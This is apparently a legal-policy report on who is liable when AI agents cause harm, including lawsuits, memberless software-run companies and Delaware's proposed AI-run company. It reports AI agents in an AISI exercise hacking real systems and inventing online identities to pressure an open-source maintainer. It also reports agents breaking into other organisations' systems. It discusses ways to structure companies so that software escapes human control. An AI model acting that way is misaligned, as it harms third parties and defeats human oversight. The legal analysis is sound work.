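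Anthropic said that both companies could have done more to prevent this, but that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a promise to do engineering work and does not accept legal liability. If a victim sued, Anthropic could still argue that Irregular should pay some or all of the damages, and Irregular could argue the same about Anthropic.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Without Anthropic's search, they would probably never have known that they might have a claim, or against whom. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic reported that these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

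The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's human maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

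AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It notified the people affected and worked with GitHub, the platform where most of this happened, to remove what the agent had left behind. Nobody had much to sue for, since negligence law compensates damage and the maintainer had mainly lost time. If the maintainer had approved the code and it had damaged users' computers, those users would have faced the same uncertainty as the timber supplier about whether to blame the developer or the deployer.

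### The lawsuits over the break-ins

Hugging Face is the most obvious plaintiff, but others brought the first cases. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A company in the same industry may have more to gain from a good relationship with OpenAI than from years of litigation, whatever its legal position.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation, and does not ask for damages. LASST says it has standing because the hack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

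LASST relies on a new California statute that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the defence most like the one in *Moffatt*, but it may not be enough. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the allegation under California's computer crime law that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them. Removing a defence does not prove that OpenAI knew, so LASST will probably have to argue either that the company knew enough about its agents' behaviour beforehand or that the court should treat the agents' knowledge as the company's. The court could also dismiss the case for lack of standing without ruling on either point.

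California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the company's own conduct. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

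Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and to order restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Unlike damages, the penalties and surrendered profits would not be based on what Hugging Face or its customers lost.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This would be a limited defence to a negligence claim, because American courts have accepted since a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that a whole industry can be careless.

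A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are also asking for an injunction.

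Criminal law has had less effect. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law, but no known prosecution has followed. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* argues that American hacking law would ordinarily prohibit the same acts by a human. It adds that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that goes on to hack. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* suggests that negligence fits the OpenAI case better, because the company deliberately switched off safeguards in an environment that turned out to be insecure.

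Hacking law is easier to apply when the developer intended the access. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that shopped on the marketplace's site using customers' accounts. The judge found that the marketplace would probably win under federal and California hacking law, and rejected the argument that the agent automatically had its user's permission to be on the site. The judge ordered the agent off the site, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

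### Which harms have not reached the courts

No judge or tribunal in *Moffatt*, *Quoine*, *Mobley* or Garcia's case accepted that an AI system alone was responsible, and only Air Canada came close to arguing it. This is some evidence against Duffy's warning, but the circumstances favoured the claimants. Moffatt, Mobley and Garcia could all name the company whose software had affected them, and B2C2 was suing over a decision that Quoine's own staff had made. The San Francisco lawsuits will be a better test of whether a company is liable for a break-in that none of its staff intended. The plaintiffs have not asked for damages for the organisations whose systems the agents entered, so a win would not compensate those organisations.

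This record contains no claim like the timber supplier's, for sales lost when one business's agent disrupts another business. Such losses may be rare so far, or victims may settle privately or decide that a lawsuit is not worth the cost. Losses may also go unnoticed, since at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the intrusion before the company told them.

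All the defendants were also established companies that a claimant could find and sue. A victim would have a harder time if the agent belonged to a company with no human in charge.

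## How software can come to control a company

Unlike an AI agent, a company can own property and make contracts. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) argues that American law already lets a program make a company's decisions with no human above it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, first published the idea in 2014, and the 2019 essay defends it against critics.

His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American business form. Its owners, called members, have limited liability, as shareholders do, but more freedom to decide how the company works. They do this in an operating agreement, a private contract that can replace most of the rules in the state's LLC statute.

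### Four steps to a company without members

Suppose a programmer has written software that rents cloud storage wholesale and resells it to small businesses. She could put it in charge of a company as follows:

1. She registers an LLC with the state and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the software, and the servers it runs on, to the company.
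4. She withdraws as a member.

The company now has no members, and nobody inside it has the authority to overrule the software. Customers can still sue the company, and regulators can still fine it.

Software can control a company through the operating agreement, which treats the program's output as the company's decision, much as a loan contract can tie the interest rate to a published index. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. A court might find such an agreement too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer ones and that the founder can add as much detail as necessary.

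The software does not have to be intelligent. Fixed rules would be enough to run a simple business, as long as the company could respond to a lawsuit, because a defendant that fails to respond can lose by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer for this before she leaves.

The programmer could still collect profits from the company after she withdraws. Several states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law. Under that act, a member who leaves loses her say in management but by default keeps her right to a share of any payouts.

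### What the program can do with a company

The program is legally the company's property and the company holds all the rights, but in practice the program decides how to use them. It can have the company sign contracts, own buildings, sue customers who do not pay and hold shares in other companies. In one of Bayern's hypothetical cases, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, which is worth $390,000 eight months later. The $40,000 gain belongs to the LLC, and the robot decides what to do with it.

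Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) gives the example of a program that encrypts people's data and demands a ransom. The program could collect the ransom in cryptocurrency without any legal status, but it could not lease an office, open a bank account or sue anyone. Creating a fake human identity would be a crime, and the fake could be exposed at any time. A company would give the program a lawful identity, and different people could act for the company without raising suspicion. LoPucki calls a company controlled by software, with no human controller, an algorithmic entity.

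Such a company would still need humans to visit the bank or appear in court, but they would be its employees or contractors. If one refused an instruction, the program could hire someone else. LoPucki quotes Bayern's line that legal personhood "can be granted by anyone who already has it", so the program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

### The deadline for finding a new member

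Lawyers dispute the step in which the founder withdraws. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. An official comment from 2013 also describes every ground for dissolution as a default, except dissolution by a court or by state administrators. If Bayern is right, the founder could write into the agreement that the company will continue without members.

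New York's statute gives him less support. According to the New York State Senate's *Dissolution* (2014), an LLC with no members dissolves unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to become a member or have an assignee become one. The representative has 180 days to do this, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

Bayern and colleagues read those last words as permission to stay memberless for as long as the agreement provides, so the programmer could set the period at 100 years. But the exception requires a replacement, whose membership counts from the moment the last member left, so legally the company was never without a member. A longer period gives the representative more time to act, but it does not obviously let the company do without members permanently.

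Utah's rule also looks like a way to fill a gap in an LLC's membership. Under the Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024), an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members unless the people entitled to most of its payouts agree on a new member and that member joins.

However, the founder needs only one favourable state. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a company that is valid there can do business elsewhere. Bayern points to Virginia, whose statute allows LLCs to start with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one.

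German lawyers have debated companies with no members since 1915, partly because a company can inherit its only owner's shares. Bayern and colleagues report that, under the prevailing view, such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

### Whether a court would accept it

Matthew Scherer argues that courts would stop the scheme. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that definitions do not set substantive rules, and that this one applies "unless the context otherwise requires". He adds that memberless LLCs are already widely used as "shelf" companies, which people form in advance and keep until they need them.

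A shelf company has no customers or debts, though, so a court could tolerate one for convenience and still reject a company that trades for years with no owner. Bayern admits the difference but says that most of Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both kinds of company.

Scherer also argues that the result is absurd and that no legislature intended it. In reply, Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. By the time anyone challenges the robot's LLC, it has owned the house for months, and the neighbours who object have suffered no legal wrong. An online service might have completed millions of transactions by then, and reversing them would often be unfair.

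This is a good argument against undoing past deals, but a court could end the company without undoing them. A dissolved LLC still exists while it sells its assets and pays its creditors, so the house purchase could stand. Bayern suggests that software might run this process too, perhaps for years. But the uniform act lets the last member's legal representative take over, and if nobody does, a court can appoint someone at the request of a person entitled to payouts.

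It is less clear who would start the case. Under the 2006 text of the uniform act, only a member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC on the ground that its activities are unlawful. Once the founder has removed the members, no one can make that request under the act. State administrators can dissolve an LLC that does not pay its fees or file its annual report, but software can easily pay the fees and file the report. Officials may have wider powers under other laws.

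### Simpler routes that keep a member

Even if Bayern is wrong about this, a founder can get much the same result without leaving a company memberless. She could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, so the 90-day period would never start. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable but accepts that this arrangement would work.

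LoPucki also tested whether a corporation needs human directors. Delaware corporations normally have a board, but state law lets a corporation's founding certificate provide otherwise. He formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate replaced the board with an LLC, and the state accepted the filing. This is decent evidence that an LLC can replace human directors, although no court has ruled on the arrangement and the filing did not put software in charge.

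A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each accept a small payment to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision. Eleven refusals would block a change, and he suggests paying 20 members to vote no every time. A founder could get the same result with four supporters of the project if the agreement required them to act unanimously and they promised one another not to interfere. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company at a member's request, but they rarely do.

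An even simpler route is for the programmer to stay on as the company's only member and let the software decide everything. Bayern thinks this gives the software little freedom, because the programmer can rewrite the agreement or take the money at any time. Her presence helps anyone the company injures, since a court can order her to intervene even if limited liability protects her savings. This arrangement also requires no legal planning, because it arises whenever an owner stops checking what the software does.

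An owner who wants to stay hidden could use a nominee, a person who is named in the paperwork but leaves the decisions to someone else, in this case the software. Bayern notes that a promoter could also name a false member. Operating agreements are generally private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it. Ownership registers help only if they name the real owner.

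A ban on zero-member LLCs would therefore achieve little by itself, because founders could comply by adding a member who has no real power or never uses the power they have.

### Why such companies might spread

LoPucki reports that Bayern saw few new dangers in memberless companies, because software with one willing human partner can already do most of what such a company would allow. LoPucki disagrees because he thinks removing the human makes a company more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. He expects these advantages to matter most in crime, where a human controller has the most to fear.

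LoPucki argues that even an unscrupulous human would refuse to do some things for profit, while software without sympathy could consider any profitable option. So far, Luna's management of Andon Market suggests otherwise. Luna gave the worker who kept arriving late months of warnings and extra training before it recommended dismissal. Stan reported that Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. But one shop is weak evidence, and LoPucki's argument requires only that some founders use less considerate software.

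LoPucki's argument about deterrence is strongest for prison. A government can threaten to jail a company's human controller, and friends and relatives can shame that person, but neither works on software. Fines might work on a program that maximises profit. Suppose the program could gain $100,000 by breaking a rule, and the fine is $1 million. If the chance of getting caught is above 10%, the expected fine is larger than the gain, so the program should obey the rule. This works only if the company has $1 million to lose. LoPucki accepts that punishment might change a software-controlled company's methods, but not its goals.

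Copying would make enforcement harder. LoPucki found that forming a new entity could cost as little as $70, and a program can run any number of them. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decided independently, the chance that at least one allowed algorithmic entities would be about 65%. Coordinated bans would reduce that chance.

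Founders may also want to escape responsibility. A founder who told the software to maximise returns and then gave up control might be hard to convict of a crime that the software later carried out, although LoPucki thinks prosecutors could bring a lesser charge for launching it recklessly. He cites a German rule that partly addresses this by making shareholders liable to the company for the resulting damage if they knowingly, or through gross negligence, leave management to someone who cannot legally be a director.

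### Competition for incorporation fees

States could change their company laws, but LoPucki doubts that they will, because they earn money by selling incorporations. In 2005 these sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A company can do business almost anywhere under the company law of the place where it was formed. If Delaware banned algorithmic entities, founders could form them in another state, and Delaware would lose the fees while its residents still dealt with the companies. He concludes that effective reform would require governments to stop competing for incorporations.

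This may overstate how much any state would lose. Delaware's income comes from ordinary businesses, and a narrow ban on companies without human controllers would not affect most of them. The harder problem is that a place with little other income could welcome the companies Delaware turned away. The states where those companies traded could still apply their own consumer and criminal laws, but they usually leave internal matters, such as who controls a company, to the place where it was formed.

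Supporters of the AIC, Delaware's proposed company run by an AI agent, use the same threat of migration to argue for legal recognition. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), autonomous commerce will move offshore, out of the reach of courts, unless it has a regulated home in the United States. A regulated home might attract operators who want customers to trust them. But if LoPucki is right about the competition, those who want to avoid regulation could still go elsewhere.

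### How far practice has gone

Andon Market's website describes the shop as San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", but neither description is legally true. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. This gave Luna wide discretion, which the lab can withdraw.

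According to Lichtenberg, Petersson has said that the lab's businesses operate with no human decision-makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims more modestly that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. The dismissal in August, which the lab prompted and reviewed, fits the post better. In Bayern's terms, Andon Labs has let software run a business but has not withdrawn from it. The shop comes closest to the passive-owner route, although its owner still steps in.

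A company whose founder has left also has to cover its own costs. LoPucki thought that a simple business, such as a network of vending machines, might support itself within months. Stan reported that Andon Market had not made a profit by August, and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, described it as loss-making in September. The $100,000 the lab gave Luna would cover about 13 months of rent, with nothing left for wages or stock. Petersson told Lichtenberg's magazine that AI does better with simpler operations and could already run a vending machine business without humans. A self-supporting algorithmic entity is therefore more likely to start with vending machines or online storage than with a shop that employs people.

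Memberless companies exist as shelf companies, but Bayern's examples of ones run by software are all hypothetical. A real one might go unnoticed, because its operating agreement would be private, its public filings could look like any other LLC's, and its customers would have little reason to ask who its members were.

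## Delaware's proposed company run by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would openly have an AI agent as its manager and operate under official supervision. It would have a single owner, called the member. Under current rules, a founder who puts software in charge of an ordinary LLC does not have to tell anyone.

The plan began with a resolution that the governor signed in July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resolution directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a framework for testing AI agents. That December, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a group to design the framework. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend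 Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026, and has no sponsor or bill number. In July, Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, relayed a local report that lawmakers would probably introduce it in 2027. On November 19, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, wrote that the state was still considering it. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

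### A supervised trial

The draft allows AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a program in which businesses test something new under supervision, with exemptions from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have 24 months to complete its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would include the state's attorney general and chief justice. Applicants would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how they would stop the agent in an emergency, and swear that they are technically able to shut it down. They could also list rules they want to be exempt from, but the agency that enforces a rule could veto the exemption. Participants would still have to obey criminal and consumer protection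 law, and would have no immunity from civil damages.

In the trial, an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that does business with it, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would prevent Andon Market from continuing to sell to walk-in customers if it became an AIC.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the product, and when the test will end. A counterparty that goes ahead accepts that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, will hear any dispute. A stranger whose computers the agent damages would not get this warning or a chance to refuse.

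The draft is less clear about what happens to an AIC when its test ends. The member must wind down the test and honour any continuing obligations. But the draft does not list the end of a test among the events that dissolve an AIC, and another provision gives AICs "perpetual duration", subject to other state law.

### The agent as manager

The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions to pursue "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The manager runs the business and is legally the AIC's agent. For AICs, the draft would therefore override McCullagh's view that an AI system cannot legally be an agent.

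The draft counts the AI agent as a "person" when that word refers to the manager. This does not make the software a legal person, because the company owns the property, makes the contracts and can sue or be sued. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the company and the member can enforce it. Under the draft, the agent has duties but no rights, although there is no penalty for the agent itself.

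The member keeps a lot of control. It chooses the agent, can change the agent's structure and training, and can dissolve the company at any time. Either the member or the agent can decide to pay out profits, so the agent cannot keep them in the company against the member's wishes. If the company loses its agent, the member has to run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

Both the agent and the member must document every action they take in a signed record. An electronic signature is enough, so for an agent that places thousands of orders, the record is in effect an automatic log. Such a log would have helped the timber supplier, who struggled mainly to prove what had gone wrong and why. The draft requires participants to keep business records for at least two years after they leave the sandbox. Two years may be too short, because some claimants can sue up to three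 years after a dissolved AIC publishes notice of its dissolution.

### What the agent knows and intends

Section 81-103 deals with laws that depend on a state of mind. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" of the agent. It also presumes that the agent intended every act it took, along with the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The presumption about intent closely resembles the one Ayres and Balkin proposed.

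Suppose an AIC had run the purchasing agent that broke into the timber supplier's inventory system. The supplier would not have to find a human who meant to break in. A court would presume that the agent intended to enter the system, because it did, and that it intended the foreseeable damage to the order records. If the agent could have worked out from its training that it had no permission, the court would presume that both the agent and the company knew this. The section expressly attributes the agent's knowledge to the company but not its intent, though a court could probably attribute intent under ordinary agency law.

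The presumption about knowledge would also change cases like *Quoine*, because a court would ask what the program could have derived rather than what the programmer had known. If an agent built on a language model sold Ether at far above the market price, the court would presume that the AIC knew the buyer had made a mistake, and could undo the sale.

That result seems right, but the presumption is very broad. A model trained on much of the world's published text can derive an enormous number of facts, including the contents of obscure patents and safety studies unrelated to its task. Since the draft only "presumes" knowledge, an AIC could probably offer evidence that its agent did not know something, but the draft does not explain what evidence would be enough.

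The section has two other limits. Delaware cannot tell courts how to interpret a federal law, so the presumption might not help the supplier under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The presumption also applies to the agent and the AIC, not to the member, so the supplier would have an easier case against the AIC but might still be unable to collect from anyone else.

### When the member has to pay

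Section 81-303 begins with the usual rule of limited liability. It then adds a shield for members of AICs that are "adequately capitalized". To qualify, an AIC must meet five conditions:

- It is able to stay in business.
- It has enough capital for the business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or investments that it can quickly turn into cash.

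The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000. A purchasing AIC with $150,000 in cash, $200,000 in timber and $120,000 in debts would pass if the business is otherwise sound. Its agent then breaks into the supplier's system and causes the $2 million loss. The shield would still apply because it depends on the company's finances at the time of the act. The company has only $350,000 in assets, which the supplier would have to share with the other creditors.

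Claimants who want to hold a company's owner liable can argue that the company was merely the owner's instrument or that it acted as the owner's agent. The shield blocks both arguments unless the AIC was short of capital at the time. Even then, the claimant has to prove their case.

Even with enough capital in the AIC, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited this kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it caused or allowed the company to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Breaking into computers is plainly outside a timber buyer's purpose, but a court might not regard one break-in as doing business. The supplier would also have to show that the member should have known about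 the break-in, and repeated warnings from the agent's log would help show this.

Jenkins reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The draft itself gives some reasons for doubt. It leaves the member liable for its own conduct under other law, so a claimant could argue that the member was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Many failures by an agent can be described that way, though the timber supplier would still have to show that the member owed it a duty of care. The draft also does not shield the developer of the underlying model.

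Another part of the draft may remove almost all of the shield's protection. Section 81-402 requires the member to put in more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets the AIC's creditors enforce this duty. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as claims that a court has not yet decided. If the supplier's claim counted at its full value, the AIC in the example would have liabilities of $2.12 million and assets of $350,000. The member would have to add about $1.87 million to restore the required margin, which would be enough to pay the supplier in full.

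A court might avoid this result by relying on section 81-303, which rules out liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". But the member's duty to add capital is a separate obligation owed to the company, and the draft expressly lets creditors enforce it. The drafters need to settle whether section 81-303 protects the member, because the supplier would recover less than $350,000 if it does and $2 million if it doesn't.

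Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, quotes the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz as saying that the incentive to enter the sandbox is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. If the member has to cover every large claim, victims are much better protected, but few businesses might apply.

### Which routes to autonomy the draft closes

The draft blocks most of the ways a founder could leave software in sole control of an AIC. It rules out a zero-member AIC by dissolving the company as soon as it has no member. There is no 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change the rule. Membership ends automatically on a member's death, dissolution or bankruptcy, so an AIC cannot outlive its owner unless the owner first transfers the whole interest to someone eligible.

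An AIC also cannot be a member of another AIC, which prevents two of them from owning each other. Each can have only one member, so Bayern's scheme of 1,000 powerless members would not work either. Only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name, so an agent could not go to court on its own initiative to collect debts or resist its owner.

Outsiders would have more power over an AIC than over an ordinary LLC. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for cause, such as unlawful activity, too little capital or business outside its purpose. During the trial period, the Secretary of State or her designee could also order an AIC to dissolve without going to court, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law or was about to harm the state's residents.

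Copying, which worried LoPucki, would also be harder. A participant would need a separate application for each product it wanted to test, and each AIC would need its own capital and owe a $1,000 annual tax.

The draft leaves some gaps in its rules on who can own an AIC. The company chapter allows a human member, but the sandbox admits only entities, so every member during the trial would be a company or something similar. That member could be an ordinary Delaware LLC, which the draft does not require humans to control. An AIC could also own an ordinary LLC that owned another AIC, because the ban covers only direct ownership. The member can designate a human representative to act for it, and the application requires a human contact, but neither person is liable for the company's debts just for holding that role.

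A committee that examined each application would probably refuse such a structure. The gaps would matter more if Delaware later let anyone create an AIC by filing a form. The billionaire Mark Cuban asked for something closer to that in April 2026, when he wrote that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a steady value. Spotlight Delaware reports that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

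The draft also does nothing about passive owners. An AIC is in effect an officially approved company with a passive owner, although its member owes it duties of loyalty and care. A founder who dislikes the conditions can still put software in charge of an ordinary LLC, because the draft does not change the existing LLC statute.

### The argument for a defined target

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a commentary in *Fortune*. They start from an argument that John Nay and others made in *Science* in 2023, that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. If such companies are possible anyway, they reason, the state may as well decide on what terms they exist. They argue that a recognised legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility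 and damages can attach" and makes the agent's conduct traceable. They add that other company forms, including the modern corporation, were controversial at first and later became common.

Both authors have a stake in the proposal. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which describes itself as Delaware's partner in the project (Norm Ai, 2026).

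Their argument is good if the alternative is an anonymous agent or an LLC with a hidden owner. A person with a claim against an AIC would find its name, member and purpose in a public filing. The claimant would also have a registered agent to serve with the lawsuit, a company with some cash, and a log of what the AI agent did. An ordinary LLC already limits its owners' liability, generally with no minimum capital and no duty to log the software's actions. This weakens the objection from Jenkins, who asks why anyone would create an entity to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, from liability.

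The argument is weaker if the deployer would otherwise run the agent in its own name. The supplier would then already have a clear defendant in the furniture maker, whose assets would all be at risk. If the furniture maker moved its purchasing into an AIC, the supplier would gain the presumptions about knowledge and intent but might lose access to those assets. Whether the supplier ended up better off would depend mostly on the minimum capital and on how courts interpreted the member's duty to add more.

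The trial would also attract operators who are willing to submit plans, keep logs and accept inspections, and these operators are the least likely to use a company to escape responsibility. Good results with them would not show that AICs were safe for everyone.

### Secret records and questions from Congress

Government Technology quotes Patrick Callahan, the AI Commission member who chaired work on the sandbox, promising tests "with regulators, and the public, involved from the start". The draft gives the public a small role. Section 8011 exempts the records that participants submit from Delaware's public records law. Committee members must keep these records confidential, though officials may share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. No one can appeal to a court against the committee's decisions to admit or expel a participant.

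The secrecy rule covers the state's copies, so a claimant could still ask a court to make the AIC hand over its own log. But other companies, journalists and researchers would have trouble learning about near misses that never led to a lawsuit, which would be among the most useful results of the experiment. Quinn's article also raises a "big transparency question" about the proposal.

The committee must publish a final report within six months after the last test ends, but interim reports are optional. If the sandbox opened six months after enactment and ran its full 30 months, it would end on the day the Act expired. Lawmakers might then have to decide whether to extend the Act before seeing the report, and the duty to write it could lapse with the Act.

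James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26 to request documents about AICs, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) covered the committee's questions four days later. The request does not stop Delaware from passing a law, but it could make some of the proposal's background public.

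### Argentina's retreat from companies without humans

Argentina's government began with a more radical plan. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. In a Financial Times article on June 4, Milei described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate, with human shareholders allowed but not required, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. By contrast, existing Argentine law has no provision for a company without people, either as its members or as representatives of member companies, according to El Cronista.

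Under the bill, an automated company could use AI to carry out functions and make management decisions, and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) could operate wholly or partly by itself through rules on a blockchain. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, thought the press had exaggerated the change. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he pointed out that AI was still not a subject of law in Argentina, and proposed giving it legal personality to regulate it.

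Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate on June 24. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the objections to the bill, which concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it in committee on August 11, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026).

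Within days the government gave up the bill's most distinctive part. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a human or legal person responsible for it, which would rule out a company with no human participation. On August 20 the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the lower house, also covers automated companies and DAOs and has "human responsibility" in its title.

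Bullrich spoke of responsible "physical" persons, but she also said the management body should include at least one legal person capable of controlling the automated systems. If a legal person is enough, another company could fill the role, much as an LLC could be the member of an AIC in Delaware. An injured party would then have to find out whether that company had any money and whether a human controlled it.

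## Why thinly funded AI companies leave others with the losses

A company cannot pay more than it has. If it has assets K and causes harm H, the most its victims can collect is the smaller of the two:

payment = min(K, H)

A company is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party with $30,000 treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make it liable for $30,000. It therefore takes too little care to prevent accidents, and it also takes on work that is too dangerous to be worth doing.

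### What a precaution is worth to a company with little to lose

Suppose an AI-run company does work that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. Having a person review the agent's riskier actions would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. This would save society $100,000 a year in expected harm, so the company ought to do it. But the company itself saves only 1% of what it would have to pay:

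| Company's assets | Most it can pay | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $60,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | No |

The break-even point is $6 million. Any company with less does better by running the higher risk.

These figures assume strict liability. The problem is milder under negligence law, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution then eliminates the company's 2% chance of losing everything instead of halving it, and the break-even point falls to $3 million. But negligence law helps only if courts can tell whether a company was careful. If victims of a careless company can prove their case only half the time, the break-even point returns to $6 million.

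Now suppose the work earns $50,000 a year before any liability. Nobody should do it, since review and expected harm would total $160,000 a year even with the precaution. A company with $1 million would do it anyway, because without the precaution its expected liability is only $20,000, which leaves it $30,000 ahead.

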